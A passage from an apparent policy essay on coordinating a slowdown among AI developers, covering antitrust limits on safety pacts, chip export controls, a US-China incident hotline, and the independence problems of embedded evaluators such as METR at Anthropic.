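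A public conditional promise might also cause legal trouble. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for telling investors the terms on which it would end a price war with its only rival. Safety is a much better cause than higher prices, but a chief executive who publicly offers to delay a product if competitors do the same should still expect legal questions.

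Rivals can, however, lawfully join together to ask the government for a rule. This is one advantage of the employees' statement, which is addressed to the government, and of Amodei's outline for a law. A statute could impose the limit or exempt certain safety agreements from competition law. A presidential signature on a voluntary accord does neither, and states and private companies can bring antitrust cases even if the federal government does not.

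### Developers that stay outside

All six companies that signed the White House accord are American. Three Chinese companies joined the Seoul commitments, two of them late, and none of the three published a framework. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot never joined. American developers could probably now reach 60 percent participation among themselves, which is what a five-year board needs in the opening example. This would be harder if a slowdown let outsiders catch up and take their customers.

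Amodei proposes that the United States keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China while the two governments negotiate limits that each could verify. The export restrictions would give American companies room to slow down. The American government has begun to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. Mowshowitz agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

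The two parts of this policy may conflict, because China has less reason to accept a common pace if it would preserve an American lead that export controls helped to create. A hotline is a modest start, but it would give each side some of the information needed for any later agreement.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Each of these proposals depends on someone being able to tell whether a developer is keeping its commitments. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making this possible. They would check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Because they work inside the company, they might be able to tell whether it is secretly racing, which an auditor who sees only finished models cannot do.

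Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside large banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors have power because the law requires banks to admit them and the government can impose heavy fines. Anthropic admits its evaluators voluntarily and could ask them to leave. Pay is another problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earn the same, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf fears something like the relationship between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of a client it could not afford to lose.

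METR's first months inside Anthropic give some support to both sides. METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic was still below its early-warning threshold, which an evaluator captured by the company would probably not have done. But METR could not overrule Anthropic's decision to remove key evidence from what it published.

That decision points to a difficulty that better pay and legal powers would not solve. Companies in an agreement on pace need to know how fast their rivals are going, but the facts that would convince them may also show them how to catch up. Evaluators could partly avoid this by telling the other companies only whether a developer had stayed within an agreed limit. Those companies would then have to trust the evaluators' judgement, so the evaluators would need to be independent of every company in the agreement.

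Evaluators would also need to be inside every company. If only Anthropic admits them, its rivals learn whether Anthropic is slowing down, but Anthropic learns nothing about its rivals. It would not find out quickly if a rival was racing, and quick detection is what keeps firms to a slower pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model.
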